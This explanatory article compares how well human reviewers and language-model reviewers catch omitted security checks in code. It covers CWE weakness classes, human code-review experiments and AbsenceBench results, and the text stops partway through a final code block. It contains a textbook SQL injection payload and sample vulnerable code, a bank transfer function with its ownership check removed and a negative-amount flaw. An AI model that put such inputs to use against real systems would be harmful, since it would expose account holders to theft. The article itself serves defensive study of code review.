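# Do language-model code reviewers catch omitted checks better than human reviewers?

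## What an omitted check is and how its detection is measured

In code review, someone other than the author reads a proposed change to a program before it goes into use. Reviewers look for mistakes, unclear code and security holes. For most of the history of software, reviewers were people, but in the last few years programmers have also used language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude.

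An omitted check is missing code that would have stopped certain values or requests. It is hard for both human and language-model reviewers to catch, since the program works as intended in ordinary use and fails only when someone sends such a value or request. *Spectrum-based Software Fault Localization* (2016), a survey of methods that find bugs by comparing which lines run in passing and failing tests, reports that missing code accounts for 30% of the real faults in Defects4J, a collection of bugs from Java programs. The survey describes such faults as generally difficult to locate. These methods rank lines by how likely they are to be faulty, so they cannot rank a line that is missing. The 30% includes every kind of missing code, and safety checks are only part of it.

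### One function, four versions

The function below, in the language Python, moves money from one bank account to another. The word `raise` stops it with an error.

```python
def transfer(user, source, target, amount):
    if user.id != source.owner_id:
        raise PermissionError("not your account")
    if amount <= 0 or amount > source.balance:
        raise ValueError("invalid amount")
    source.balance -= amount
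    target.balance += amount
```

The code runs two checks before the transfer. The first checks that the requester owns the account being debited. The second rejects amounts that are zero, negative or larger than the balance. A real bank would need more safeguards, because two simultaneous transfers could still make the balance wrong, but this version is correct for the example.

Reviewers mostly see a change as a diff, a display in which a minus sign marks each deleted line and a plus sign each added one. Suppose a colleague proposes this:

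```diff
-    if user.id != source.owner_id:
-        raise PermissionError("not your account")
```

Without those two lines, any customer can empty any account. The function now has an omitted check, which is a missing test that the code needs for safety or correctness. The test may concern input, permission, a bound, or another function's return value.

Another colleague leaves the ownership test alone and shortens the test on the amount:

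```diff
-    if amount <= 0 or amount > source.balance:
+    if amount > source.balance:
```

The new line still stops people from spending money they do not have, but it no longer stops a negative amount. A customer who transfers −500 to a stranger gains 500, because subtracting a negative number adds to the balance, and the stranger loses 500. This fault is listed as *CWE-839* in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue of types of software fault kept by the American non-profit MITRE. One example in the entry is a withdrawal function that compares the amount with a maximum of 350 but with no minimum, so a negative withdrawal pays the customer. A weakened condition is a check that is present but lets through cases it should stop. The distinction between a weakened condition and an omitted check is partly a convention, since one could equally say that the test for a lower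 bound is missing. It still matters for review, because a reviewer who sees some test on `amount` may assume that the necessary check is there.

A change can also take nothing away and add one line:

```diff
+    log.info("transfer by %s, session %s", user.id, user.session_key)
```

Both tests are still in place, but the program now writes each customer's session key, the secret that keeps a person logged in, to a log file. Anyone who can open the file can act as any of those customers. This is an inserted flaw, meaning harmful or faulty code that somebody added and a reader can see on the page.

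### The check that nobody wrote

All of those diffs mark where the fault is. Now suppose that `transfer` is new and its author never thought about ownership. The diff contains only added lines, all of them sensible, so the reviewer has no faulty line to point at. The finished program is the same, character for character, as the one that results from deleting the two lines, but the reviewer now has to notice that a check is missing without seeing it removed.

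To notice an omitted check, a reviewer needs some idea of what the code should contain. A specification can provide this if one exists and states what the program must refuse as well as what it must do. Similar code nearby can also provide it, unless the check is missing there too. For example, if `pay_bill` and `close_account` in the same file both begin by comparing the user with the owner, `transfer` looks odd without that comparison. Without either source, the reviewer has to imagine an attack, which people often do not do. In an experiment reported in *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (Braz, Fregnan and colleagues, 2021), developers were more likely to miss an omission when the code displayed no familiar attack.

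Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, study errors in answer keys and test suites written by language models, a task related to code review but distinct from it. They explain that a reviewer can challenge a wrong entry by reading it, but has to redo the author's work to find a missing one. When they planted both kinds of error, models detected added wrong entries six to seven times as often as omissions. On a measure that corrects for false alarms on faultless keys, models scored 0.30 for additions and 0.09 for omissions, and the confidence interval for omissions includes zero.

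That study dates from August 2026 but mainly tested the older Qwen2.5 models, which answered in one go without extended reasoning. Its follow-up shows that reasoning can change the results. In a related task, models did worse at listing all the members of a set than at judging candidates one by one. GPT-5.1's deficit nearly disappeared when it could reason before answering, provided that a short rule defined the set. Reasoning did not help GPT-5.1 when it had to write tests for code from a prose description and examples. An omitted check could resemble either case. Some projects have a short written rule, such as "Every function that touches an account compares the user with the owner", while in others the rule is unwritten and only a few senior programmers know it.

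### The standard classes of weakness

People who record vulnerabilities sort them by CWE entry, and three entries bear directly on omitted checks.

Missing authorization is the absence of a check on whether a user may perform an action or see a record. An example in MITRE's *CWE-862* is a message board that correctly checks that a visitor has logged in, then displays whichever private message the visitor requests by number, without checking that the message is for that visitor. A reviewer who sees the login check at the top of the program could easily assume that access is properly controlled.

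Improper input validation is a broader class than omitted checks. MITRE's *CWE-20* defines it to include programs that do not validate their input and programs that validate it incorrectly. A detection rate for this class alone therefore does not distinguish omitted checks from weakened conditions.

An unchecked return value occurs when a program calls a function and continues without checking whether the call succeeded. MITRE's *CWE-252* attributes this to assumptions such as "this function call can never fail". In one of its examples, a program tries to drop its special privileges, does not check the result, and keeps running with those privileges when the attempt fails.

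MITRE also ranks the classes by danger, most recently in its *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses*, which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency announced on 11 December 2025 in a bulletin of the same title. The table also includes some classes closely related to the three.

| Class | Kind of fault | Rank in 2025 | Rank the year before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing authorization | omitted check | 4 | 9 |
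| NULL pointer dereference | frequent result of an unchecked return value | 13 | 21 |
| Incorrect authorization | often a weakened condition | 17 | 18 |
| Improper input validation | omitted check or weakened condition | 18 | 12 |
| Missing authentication for a critical function | omitted check | 21 | 25 |
| Unchecked return value | omitted check | below 40 | not listed |

Unchecked return values are not in the Top 25 or MITRE's *2025 "On the Cusp"* list, which covers places 26 to 40. They affect the ranking only through their consequences, such as a crash when a program uses an empty result as if it were real.

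The ranks are a rough guide. MITRE computes them from how common a class is and how severe its cases are on average. According to MITRE's *News & Events* (2026), it changed the method for 2025, so some of the movement in the ranks may come from that change. MITRE also discourages people from filing real vulnerabilities under improper input validation, because narrower entries exist, so the rank of 18 probably understates how often input goes unchecked. A higher rank also doesn't necessarily mean more known attacks. MITRE counts no entries for missing authorization, ranked fourth, in CISA's catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited, and 11 for missing authentication, ranked twenty-first.

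Some omitted checks are easier to find than others. MITRE rates automated static analysis (software that searches source code without running it) as highly effective for finding unchecked return values but limited for finding missing authorization. Code should almost always check what a function returned, so a tool can search for places where it doesn't. Authorization has no similar rule because some pages are meant for everybody, and a tool that flags every function without a permission test will flag those too. Only somebody who knows what the program is for can tell a public page from one that is missing a check. Language models might help here, since they can read documentation and comments along with the code.

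### Three forms of model review

A model reviewer is a language model, alone or inside a tool, used to find faults in code. Setups differ in how much of the program the model receives, which may matter as much as the choice of model when detecting omitted checks.

In the simplest setup, a researcher pastes a snippet into a single prompt and asks whether it has a flaw. The model then has only the text of `transfer` and what it learned in training. It can't see `pay_bill` or check whether another part of the program compares the user with the owner before calling `transfer`, in which case the function is fine. Some snippets can't be judged safe or unsafe on their own, so a verdict of "unsafe" may be only a reasonable suspicion.

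When a programmer proposes a change, a review bot passes the diff and some of the surrounding code to a model, then posts the model's comments next to the changed lines. The diff includes deleted lines, so the model can read a check that the change removes, but if nobody ever wrote the check, the model has little more information than one given a pasted snippet.

An agent is a model that uses tools in a loop. It can search the repository (the project's files), open every function that calls `transfer`, read the documentation and often run the tests. It can therefore gather the evidence a careful human colleague would want, such as how neighbouring functions treat ownership. But when an agent searches a finished program with no proposed change or history to consult, it cannot tell whether a missing check was removed or never written.

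Human reviewers also do worse when the evidence is far from the changed code. *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?* (2021), a study of Google's Chromium OS project, found that reviewers were more likely to identify flaws that can be explained with a few lines of context, and more likely to miss faults in input validation and authentication management. A model's score on pasted snippets is thus weak evidence of how an agent would handle the same fault in the fault's original repository, and the score could be too high or too low.

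### Counting hits and false alarms

Recall is the share of the real faults that a reviewer reports. Precision is the share of the reviewer's reports that are real faults. A false alarm is a report of a fault that is not there. Many studies merge recall and precision into the F1 score, their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, stays near the lower of the two, so a reviewer cannot score high by flagging everything or by flagging only the one fault it is sure of.

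If 10 of 1,000 proposed changes omit a check, a reviewer with 50% recall reports 5 of them. If it also raises a false alarm on 5% of the 990 sound changes, it adds about 50 false reports. Only about one in eleven of the roughly 55 reports is correct, so precision is 9% and F1 is about 0.16.

Now give the same reviewer a test set in which half the changes are flawed, as many laboratory tests do. Out of 1,000 changes it finds 250 of the 500 faults and raises 25 false alarms. Precision is 91% and F1 is 0.65, though nothing about the reviewer is different. Chen and colleagues give the general relation. If *b* is the share of changes that are flawed, *r* the recall and *f* the false-alarm rate, then

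precision = *b r* ÷ (*b r* + (1 − *b*) *f*)

and when *b* is small the false alarms swamp everything else. In the example, raising recall from 50% to a perfect 100% lifts precision only to 17%. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 5% to 0.5% lifts it to 50%. Plain accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, is worse than useless here: somebody who approves all 1,000 changes unread scores 99%, and the reviewer who finds half of the faults scores 95%.

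Measuring recall also requires knowing how many faults there were, which nobody knows in a working project. A team can estimate precision by checking each report, but omissions that no one reported stay uncounted until an accident or an attack reveals them. Experimenters get round this with seeded defects, which are faults they put into the code themselves. *Groundability, Not Scale Alone* (October 2026) tested six models, including GPT-4.1, which had been superseded by then, on 37 correct patches and 34 from which the experimenters had deleted a known piece. The deleted piece was an import (a line that makes other code available) that the remaining code still used, the working part behind an interface that stayed in place, or a branch of the logic that the program can run without.

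Of these deletions, only the missing branch closely resembles an omitted check. A reviewer can find a missing import by comparing the names a program uses with those it imports, without knowing what the program should refuse. The study's caveat about natural cases is that "real omissions do not let us choose what is missing". There are also only 34 altered patches, so catching one more or one fewer changes a model's recall by about three percentage points.

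Experimenters must also decide what counts as detecting an omitted check. Suppose a reviewer rejects the version of `transfer` without its ownership test, but complains only that the function keeps no log. This counts as a detection if the study records only "accept" or "reject", but not under a stricter standard that requires the reviewer to name the missing test. The task also becomes easier if the prompt names the missing item and asks for confirmation, because the reviewer no longer has to do the hard part of working out what should be there.

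## Experiments on human reviewers

In 2021 Braz and colleagues had 146 people review a change to a Java program that accepted input from outside users without validating it. Some participants reviewed a version that was open to a well-known attack, with a visible clue to that attack in the code. The others reviewed a version that set no bound on a number and so accepted negative values. Participants found the vulnerability to the well-known attack about three times as often as the missing bound.

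### One missing validation in two versions

The researchers wrote the change themselves so that no participant would already know the code. It is about 140 lines long and lets a company manage its employees' vacations. Participants read it as a diff in an online tool that looks like Gerrit, a widely used review system. They knew the study was about code review, but the researchers did not mention security until the first review was over.

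In the version that 80 people received, the program looks up an employee by pasting text from the user into a query in SQL, the usual language for databases:

```java
String query = "SELECT * FROM tblemployees WHERE employeeID='" + employeeID + "'";
```

An attacker can supply `' OR '1'='1` in place of an employee number. The opening quotation mark ends the employee number early, and the rest adds a condition that is always true, so the database returns every employee. This attack, known as SQL injection, appears in textbooks and even in a web comic.

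The version that 66 people received takes a whole number from the user and never checks its limits. A negative number benefits the user in a way the company did not intend, much like the negative transfer in the bank example. No line in this version looks like a textbook attack. Validating the input fixes both versions, and the change contains all the code a reviewer needs to spot the danger.

| | SQL injection | Unbounded quantity |
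|---|---|---|
| Participants | 80 | 66 |
| Found it in the first review | 52 (65%) | 14 (21%) |
| Found it after a warning | 13 of the other 28 (46%) | 7 of the other 52 (13%) |
| Never found it | 15 (19%) | 45 (68%) |

The odds of finding a flaw are the number of people who found it divided by the number who missed it. In the first review, they were 52 ÷ 28 = 1.86 for the SQL injection and 14 ÷ 52 = 0.27 for the unbounded quantity. Dividing the first by the second, before rounding, gives an odds ratio of 6.90 (95% confidence interval 3.27 to 14.57). The paper describes this as developers being seven times more likely to detect the SQL injection, but that is the ratio of the odds, not of the probabilities. Developers detected the SQL injection 65% of the time and the unbounded quantity 21% of the time, so they were about three times as likely to detect the SQL injection. The paper's text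 gives 18% for the unbounded quantity, but its table gives 14 of 66, which is 21%. The table is probably right, because it matches both the odds ratio and the overall detection rate of 45%.

Carelessness does not explain the gap. The researchers had also planted an ordinary bug, a mishandled corner case, in both versions. In the SQL group, 39 of 80 people found it, as did 37 of 66 in the group whose version had the unbounded quantity. More than half of the second group therefore read closely enough to find an ordinary mistake, but only about a fifth noticed the missing bound.

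After the first review, the researchers told everyone that the change contained a vulnerability, without saying what kind, and let people who had missed it look again. Nearly half of those who had missed the SQL injection now found it, but only 7 of 52 found the missing bound. Even with a warning and a second look, two thirds of the group given the missing bound never found it. In all, 60 people never found the flaw in their version. The warning may not explain all 20 late discoveries, because no group got a second look without a warning.

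### The reasons people gave

Reviewers who spotted the SQL injection mostly said they recognized it, either because it was common and easy to notice (18 mentions) or because they had experience with it (13). Those who found the missing bound described a routine, such as checking every input that comes from a user (10 mentions). One wrote, "I always consider function inputs and outputs, especially if user-provided." Such a routine seems important for finding omitted checks in general, because reviewers can ask about every input even when there is nothing in the code to recognize.

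The reviewers who never found the missing bound blamed a lack of attention (10 mentions), a focus on other aspects of the code (9) or a lack of knowledge (6). Another eight said they had mistaken the corner-case bug for the vulnerability. They knew something was wrong and seem to have stopped looking once they found that bug. This probably explains only some of the misses, because the researchers found no statistical link between finding the corner-case bug and finding the vulnerability. All of these explanations came from people who had just seen the answer, so they are weaker evidence than the counts.

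In a statistical model of the first review, people did better if they said they actively think about vulnerabilities when writing code, or if they reviewed code often. Neither having taken a security course nor years of professional experience made a significant difference once the model accounted for the other factors.

### What the comparison isolates

Braz and colleagues randomly assigned the versions to reviewers, so the difference in detection should come from the versions. Both lack input validation, so the experiment isolates the combined effect of an attack's visibility and familiarity on whether reviewers find the same underlying fault. It cannot separate the two, because the SQL version contains a line that reviewers can point to and that is also well known. The experiment therefore cannot show how reviewers would do with a visible line that few of them recognize, or with a missing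 check that they all know to look for.

The experiment also has no version with deliberately added malicious code, so it does not directly compare omitted checks with inserted flaws. It also has no version in which the diff deletes an existing bound. Every participant received a change with a vulnerability, so the counts give recall but no false-alarm rate.

The result also comes from a single code change with one missing bound. The participants were volunteers from programmers' forums, social media and the researchers' own contacts, and the data include only 146 of the 472 people who opened the study's first page. Most worked in software, but they had no stake in the vacation program. The researchers acknowledge that people may read more attentively when they review their own project's code.

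### Asking for a security review

Many reviewers do not look for security problems unless somebody brings them up. In *Software Security during Modern Code Review*, Braz and Bacchelli (2022) asked 182 practitioners what kinds of issues they focus on in review, and only 9 mentioned security. Once the survey brought up security, 111 said they always consider it. Some of the 111 may have said so because it sounded responsible. Either way, a reviewer who does not think of security unprompted is unlikely to ask what happens when a number is negative.

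Simply asking might therefore help. Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Less is More* with 150 participants and a new 160-line Java change that registers users for a web service. The change contained two flaws. After a database error, the program writes the user's email address and unencrypted password to a log file. It also protects stored passwords with MD5, an old scrambling method that attackers can now break quickly.

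The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. The first got no special instructions. The second learned that the researchers were interested in security issues and read a definition of a vulnerability. The third and fourth got the same security instructions plus a checklist, which had 22 general questions for the third group and 7 questions chosen to fit this change for the fourth. Both checklists covered the two flaws.

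| Condition | Participants | Found the logged password | Found the use of MD5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No special instructions | 33 | 1 (3%) | 7 (21%) |
| Security instructions | 41 | 19 (46%) | 25 (61%) |
| Instructions and general checklist | 35 | 16 (46%) | 20 (57%) |
| Instructions and tailored checklist | 41 | 19 (46%) | 28 (68%) |

(The paper prints 61% in the last cell, but 28 of 41 is 68%.)

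Of the 33 people without instructions, 8 (24%) found at least one vulnerability, compared with 84 of the 117 people (72%) in the three groups asked to focus on security. That is a very large gain for an instruction that takes little effort to give. The paper reports that people who were asked to focus on security were eight times more likely to find a vulnerability, but this is again an odds ratio. The odds were 8 ÷ 25 = 0.32 without the instruction and 84 ÷ 33 = 2.55 with it.

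Asking for security also changes the code people write. Braz and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Naiakshina and colleagues in which 40 students wrote code to store passwords. None of the students whose task didn't mention security stored the passwords safely, while 12 of the 20 who were told to store them safely achieved at least some protection. An author and a reviewer who both think only about whether the features work can therefore overlook the same security gap.

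It is less clear how far the gain carries over to omitted checks, because neither flaw in the 2022 experiment was an omitted check like the one in the vacation program. The logged password is an inserted flaw, much like the session key in the bank example, and the outdated method is named in the code, so a person looking for security problems can find both by reading the code. The vacation program is a better guide to omissions, and there a warning helped only 13% of the people who had missed the unbounded quantity. However, those people had already failed once, so requesting a security review at the start might help a larger share.

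Most reviewers who were given no instructions also missed the logged password, even though it was in plain view. Only 1 in 33 found it, compared with the 21% who found the missing bound in the earlier experiment. The two experiments used different code and participants, so these rates are not directly comparable. The person who found the password worked at a bank that sends its staff warning emails about sensitive information in logs. Familiarity with a fault may matter more than whether it is an addition or an omission.

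### Why the checklists added nothing

In the 2022 experiment, adding a checklist to the security instructions made no detectable difference, even though a checklist tells reviewers what ought to be in the code. Participants had to mark each question yes, no or irrelevant, and the tool warned them about any they left unanswered. Of the 76 people with a checklist, 32 found it helpful. One participant had overlooked the data going to the log and went back to look after reading the relevant question.

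Others ignored their checklist or read it only after finishing the review. Some lacked the knowledge to answer its questions. Asking whether the program uses a strong method to protect passwords doesn't help a reviewer who believes, as one participant did, that MD5 is strong. This kind of knowledge matters less for a missing bound, because the reviewer only has to ask what a negative number would do. A checklist might therefore help more with omitted checks than it did with these flaws, but no participant in either experiment used a checklist to review code with an omitted check.

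The experiment was also too small to rule out a useful effect. For the logged password, the paper's estimate and standard error imply that the general checklist could have done anything from cutting the odds of detection by more than half to nearly quadrupling them.

A more serious gap is that Braz and colleagues could not measure how often a request for a security review makes people object to sound code, because every participant reviewed flawed code, as in the vacation experiment. An older experiment, from 2013, gives some reason to worry. Researchers hired 30 developers to review a small web application for security. It had seven known vulnerabilities of three types: SQL injection, cross-site scripting (where an attacker gets a page to run the attacker's code in a visitor's browser) and cross-site request forgery (where the site fails to check that a logged-in user meant to send a request).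 The last is an omitted check. Nobody found all seven, and more experience did not necessarily make a reviewer more accurate.

The developers who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more false ones, so some of the difference between them may reflect willingness to report problems rather than skill. If security instructions mainly increase that willingness, they raise both recall and false alarms. In a working project, where few changes are flawed, precision could then fall sharply. The instructions may still be worthwhile, but the eightfold figure measures only their benefit and leaves out any added false alarms.

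Searches in October 2026 found no experiment from 2025 or 2026 on whether people notice omitted validation. Newer work looks at how people respond to code with an AI label. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) lists an experiment by Singh and colleagues in which 385 developers accepted or rejected correct and incorrect revisions under human or AI labels. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026), researchers tracked people's eyes while they reviewed changes labelled as written by a language model. Neither experiment studied omitted checks, and people who work from a model's review are a separate case. The best human figures for a missing bound are therefore five years old, although there is no obvious reason unaided reviewers would have become much better at noticing one.

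### What reviewers caught and missed at Chromium OS

Records of real reviews show what people do with code that they know and have to maintain, but recall is much harder to measure from these records than in an experiment. *Identifying the characteristics of vulnerable code changes* (2014) identifies 413 vulnerable changes among 267,046 review requests from ten open-source projects, or about one in 650. It gives no recall figure because it doesn't count the vulnerable changes that reviewers let through.

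*Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?* compares 516 Chromium OS reviews from 2011 to 2019 in which somebody caught a security defect with 374 in which reviewers approved a change that contributed to one. The mix of defects was very different in the two groups.

| Class of defect | Caught in review | Escaped review |
|---|---|---|
| Use of a dangerous function | 53 | 0 |
| Access outside the bounds of a memory buffer | 42 | 16 |
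| Unchecked or mishandled exceptional conditions | 58 | 22 |
| Improper input validation | 9 | 72 |
| Improper access control | 8 | 58 |
| Insufficient verification of data authenticity | 0 | 13 |

The researchers gathered the caught and escaped Chromium OS defects by different methods, so the totals depend on how hard they searched for each. To find caught defects, they searched review comments for 105 security-related keywords and then read the promising ones. To find escaped defects, they took 239 security bugs that the project had later fixed and traced each to the changes that caused it. The table omits any escaped defect that nobody has discovered. For these reasons, the 9 caught input validation faults out of 81 don't establish that reviewers catch 11% of such faults.

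Comparing one class with another is safer only if the search was equally likely to find each class, and it probably was not. The keywords include "buffer", "overflow" and the names of several dangerous functions, such as `strcpy`, but not "validate", "bounds" or "negative". The search would have missed a reviewer's comment such as "what if this is negative?" unless it also contained a listed word. The table therefore probably understates how well people catch input validation defects relative to dangerous functions. Missing keywords explain less of the result for access control, where reviewers caught only 8 defects and 58 escaped, because the list does include "permission", "privilege", "authenticate" and "bypass".

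Tracing an omitted check to its origin is also difficult, because version-control software records who last changed each line but has no record of a missing line. When a repair had added new lines, the researchers therefore traced the history of the existing lines just before and after them, because security fixes often consist of extra checks. They then went through the results by hand. The method is reasonable, but it involves some guesswork about which review should have caught the omission.

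Even with these problems, the table suggests that people can catch some kinds of omission. Reviewers caught most of the recorded defects in two relevant classes: access outside a memory buffer, which often results from a missing bounds check, and exceptional conditions, which include unchecked return values. C programmers learn early to look for both kinds of fault, but access control has no general rule, which also makes it hard for automated tools. The pattern fits the vacation experiment, where people did well on faults they had learned to look for.

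In the same study, reviewers were less likely to catch a security defect when the change touched many directories, which fits the idea that people struggle when the evidence is spread out. Their odds of catching a defect were 4.55 times as high when the change fixed an earlier bug, perhaps because people read bug fixes with more suspicion.

Developers who had done more reviews overall were less likely to catch a defect. The paper suggests fatigue or a lack of time per review as possible causes. Frequent reviewers did better in the vacation experiment, but those volunteers had only one change to read and no others waiting, which may explain the difference. Reviewers at Chromium OS also did better when they had handled a larger share of the past reviews of the same file. Someone who knows a file well has a better idea of which checks belong in it, though the study did not test whether this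 helped reviewers catch omitted checks specifically.

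## Tests of whether models notice removed lines

None of the experiments on people compared a removed line with an added line in the same code. Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) made that kind of comparison with language models in *AbsenceBench*. They gave 14 models an original document and a copy with some lines removed, and asked which lines were missing. When the documents were code changes, the best model had an F1 score of 40.0%. When they added lines instead, all three models they tested this way scored at least 86.2%.

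The gap is large, but it doesn't show that models miss omitted checks in code review, because the test is easier than review in some ways and harder in others. And in a 2026 rerun, a newer model found nearly all the removed lines but scored badly because it also listed many lines that were still there.

### How AbsenceBench works

AbsenceBench is a benchmark, a fixed set of problems for comparing models. For each problem, a program deletes about 10% of a document's elements, such as lines of a poem. The model receives the original and the shortened copy and has to list exactly the missing elements. The two documents together average about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), which is short for these models.

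The benchmark has three kinds of document:

- Poems of 100 to 1,000 lines. The prompt presents the copy as a student's recitation and asks which lines the student missed.
- Sequences of numbers in rising, falling or random order. A copy of 117, 121, 125, 129 might lack 121.
- Pull requests, which are proposed changes on the code-sharing site GitHub. These are real diffs with 10 to 200 changed lines, from 20 very active projects. The program deletes only added or deleted lines that appear once in the diff.

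For pull requests, the prompt describes a developer who has edited the history of a change and wants to check that the new version still merges the same lines. The model sees the original diff and the new one, and has to say which changed lines are missing, "if any".

In one of the paper's examples, a diff adds a table of characters for a program to replace, but the benchmark has removed the entry for `<`. In a program that cleans users' text before putting it on a web page, the missing entry could let an attacker insert code. But the benchmark removes lines without regard to what they do, and the model doesn't have to explain why a missing line matters.

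A model that copied out the whole original would have perfect recall, but only about 10% of its lines would be correct, so its F1 score would be about 18%.

The table gives F1 scores, in percent, for some of the models in the 2025 test. "Thinking" means the model wrote out reasoning before it answered.

| Model | Poems | Number sequences | Pull requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking | 87.3 | 95.4 | 30.9 |
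| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 79.3 | 85.2 | 26.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking | 72.7 | 96.0 | 40.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 73.5 | 91.4 | 35.7 |
| o3-mini, thinking | 65.0 | 78.1 | 38.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 54.3 | 57.5 | 36.2 |
| GPT-4o | 38.4 | 48.1 | 39.4 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 4.9 | 21.9 | 17.3 |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking was almost perfect on numbers, but its score on pull requests was only 40.0%, the highest of the models tested. GPT-4o did about half as well as Claude on poems and numbers but scored within a point of it on pull requests. The skill that separates the models on poems therefore doesn't seem to be what limits them on code.

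Reasoning helped only a little. The paper reports a 7.9% relative improvement, averaged over the two models tested with and without it. On pull requests, Gemini gained 4.7 percentage points and Claude 4.3. Over the whole benchmark, reasoning used about 8,000 extra tokens per problem, more than the two documents contain.

Document length explains very little of the difficulty with code. In a further test on three models, the combined length of the two documents accounted for 55% of the variation in scores on poems but only 8% on pull requests. The same test varied the share of missing lines from zero to half, and models did worse when fewer lines were missing, especially on poems and numbers. Fu and colleagues suggest that scattered gaps are harder to find than long runs of missing lines. Part of the effect may also be arithmetic, since a fixed number of false reports lowers precision more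 when there are fewer real omissions. Either way, the worse performance with fewer missing lines is a bad sign for code review, where an omitted check may be one or two lines in a change of several hundred.

### Inserted lines and marked gaps

Fu and colleagues then ran two variations on three of the models, without thinking. In one, they inserted extra lines into the copy at the same rate instead of removing lines. In the other, they removed lines as before but left a placeholder at each gap, either the words "missing line" in angle brackets or a row of ten underscores. These are the F1 scores for pull requests:

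| Model | Lines removed | Removed, gaps marked with underscores | Removed, gaps marked "missing line" | Lines inserted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.7 | 61.3 | 64.9 | 97.1 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 31.3 | 36.5 | 46.8 | 92.1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 29.0 | 36.5 | 46.8 | 86.2 |

(The paper gives identical figures for GPT-4.1-mini and Llama 4 Maverick in both placeholder columns. This could be a coincidence or a copying error.)

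The paper's two headline percentages use different scales. The 56.9% it reports is how many percentage points lower scores were for omissions than for insertions, averaged over poems and pull requests. On pull requests alone, the drop was between 57 and 61 points. The 35.7% improvement it reports from placeholders is a relative gain of about 16 points, averaged over both placeholders and all three kinds of document.

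### The attention explanation

Fu and colleagues suggest that the difficulty comes from the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. A transformer relates the parts of a text to one another through a mechanism called attention. Each token has a key, a list of numbers that other tokens can match against. When the model processes a token, it computes a query and compares it with the keys of the tokens it can see. Leaving out a scaling factor, the weight on token *i* is

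weight on *i* = exp(*q* · *kᵢ*) ÷ Σⱼ exp(*q* · *kⱼ*)

where *q* is the query, *kᵢ* is the key of token *i*, and the sum runs over all the visible tokens. The model then uses these weights to average the information that the tokens carry. An inserted line has keys, so a query can match it. A line that isn't in the copy has no keys there, so no query can land on the gap.

The attention weights also always add up to one. *Abstention and Noise Filtering* (2026) points out that when a query matches nothing relevant, its full weight must still go to irrelevant items. A failed search therefore doesn't produce a clear "not found". The paper also describes newer designs with a learned gate that can let part of the model contribute nothing in such a case, so this limit may not apply equally to every model.

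The placeholder experiment fits the explanation. A placeholder gives the gap a key, and all three models did better with one. But placeholders also reveal where the gaps are and how many there are, so a model only has to find the neighbouring lines in the original and copy the text between them. This would make the task easier for people too, even though they don't read with transformer attention. Fu and colleagues could have separated the two effects by giving the locations of the gaps in the instructions and leaving the copy unmarked. If that had raised scores just as much, the benefit would have come from knowing the locations rather than from having something to attend to.

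Missing keys can't fully explain why models fail to notice removed lines. On pull requests, the better placeholder closed between a quarter and a half of the difference between the removal and insertion scores. Claude 3.7 Sonnet still scored only 64.9% when the copy marked every gap.

The theory itself also has a problem, because the removed line is still in the original, which the model is also given. The model could look for each line of the original in the copy. It would have to register that a search failed, and there is some evidence that attention can do this for specific words. *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) describes a feature (a pattern of activity inside a model) that switches on for a certain combination of words unless the word "twitter" also appears. That word draws attention away from the others and suppresses the feature, so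 the feature implicitly encodes the absence of "twitter".

This evidence better fits a narrower version of the explanation, in which models can check whether a particular item is present but have trouble when nobody has told them what to look for.

### A rerun on a newer model

A model can get an F1 score of 40% with 40% recall and 40% precision, or by finding every removed line while three quarters of the lines it lists are wrong. Fu and colleagues report only the F1 score, so their results don't show which of these happened.

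*Croissant Tasks* (Benjelloun, Bianco and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard format for describing experiments so that an AI agent can rebuild them. Its five trial cases included AbsenceBench, which the researchers ran in 2026 on Claude 4 Sonnet, a model from 2025. The model scored 98.6% on poems, 100% on number sequences and 44.7% on pull requests.

On the 887 pull requests, the model's recall was 99.9% and its precision was 28.8%. It listed an average of 13.1 lines as missing per pull request, when only 3.8 were. By these figures, it overlooked about three of more than 3,300 removed lines and made 8,277 false reports. The high recall suggests that models can perceive gaps.

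The wording of the prompt made a large difference. The 44.7% came from the original AbsenceBench prompt, which tells the model to consider only changed lines. With a more generic prompt, the model listed 26.1 lines per pull request. Recall fell to 92.6% and precision to 13.4%, giving an F1 score of 23.4%, not far above the roughly 18% for copying out everything.

The rerun followed a different procedure from the 2025 test. Benjelloun and colleagues' first attempt went badly on long prompts, so they processed the problems in chunks of 80, checked that no answers were missing or out of order, and reran some chunks. These changes raised the F1 score over all three kinds of document from 71.3% to 96.1%, so the improvement on poems may come as much from the procedure as from the newer model. They also don't say whether the model could run scripts. A correct script would have avoided the false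 reports on pull requests, but a script could explain the perfect score on numbers.

An answer key that doesn't list every line missing from the copies could also produce high recall with low precision. Reading a sample of the reports counted as false would show whether the key is incomplete.

Neither paper tested a model released in 2026. Wizwand's *Omission Detection on AbsenceBench (val)*, a leaderboard updated in May 2026, lists the rerun under Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the scores it lists match the paper's scores for Claude 4 Sonnet. The benchmark's official site, AbsenceBench's *Language Models Can't Tell What's Missing*, still ranked Gemini 2.5 Flash first in June 2026. Searches in October 2026 found no AbsenceBench result for a current model, but they did not cover every new model by name.

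### Deleted checks and checks that never existed

If someone deletes the ownership check from `transfer`, an ordinary diff still shows the line `if user.id != source.owner_id`, so an attention query has keys to match. AbsenceBench removes lines from the diff itself, as if the review tool had failed to display part of the change. Finding a deleted check in an ordinary diff is therefore closer to the insertion test, although the model still has to recognize that the deletion is dangerous.

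The AbsenceBench task does resemble one real job, which is making sure that no lines got lost when somebody combined two sets of changes. A short program does that job better than any of the models. Because the benchmark removes only lines that occur once in a diff, two lines of Python are enough to solve the pull-request problems:

```python
kept = set(copy)
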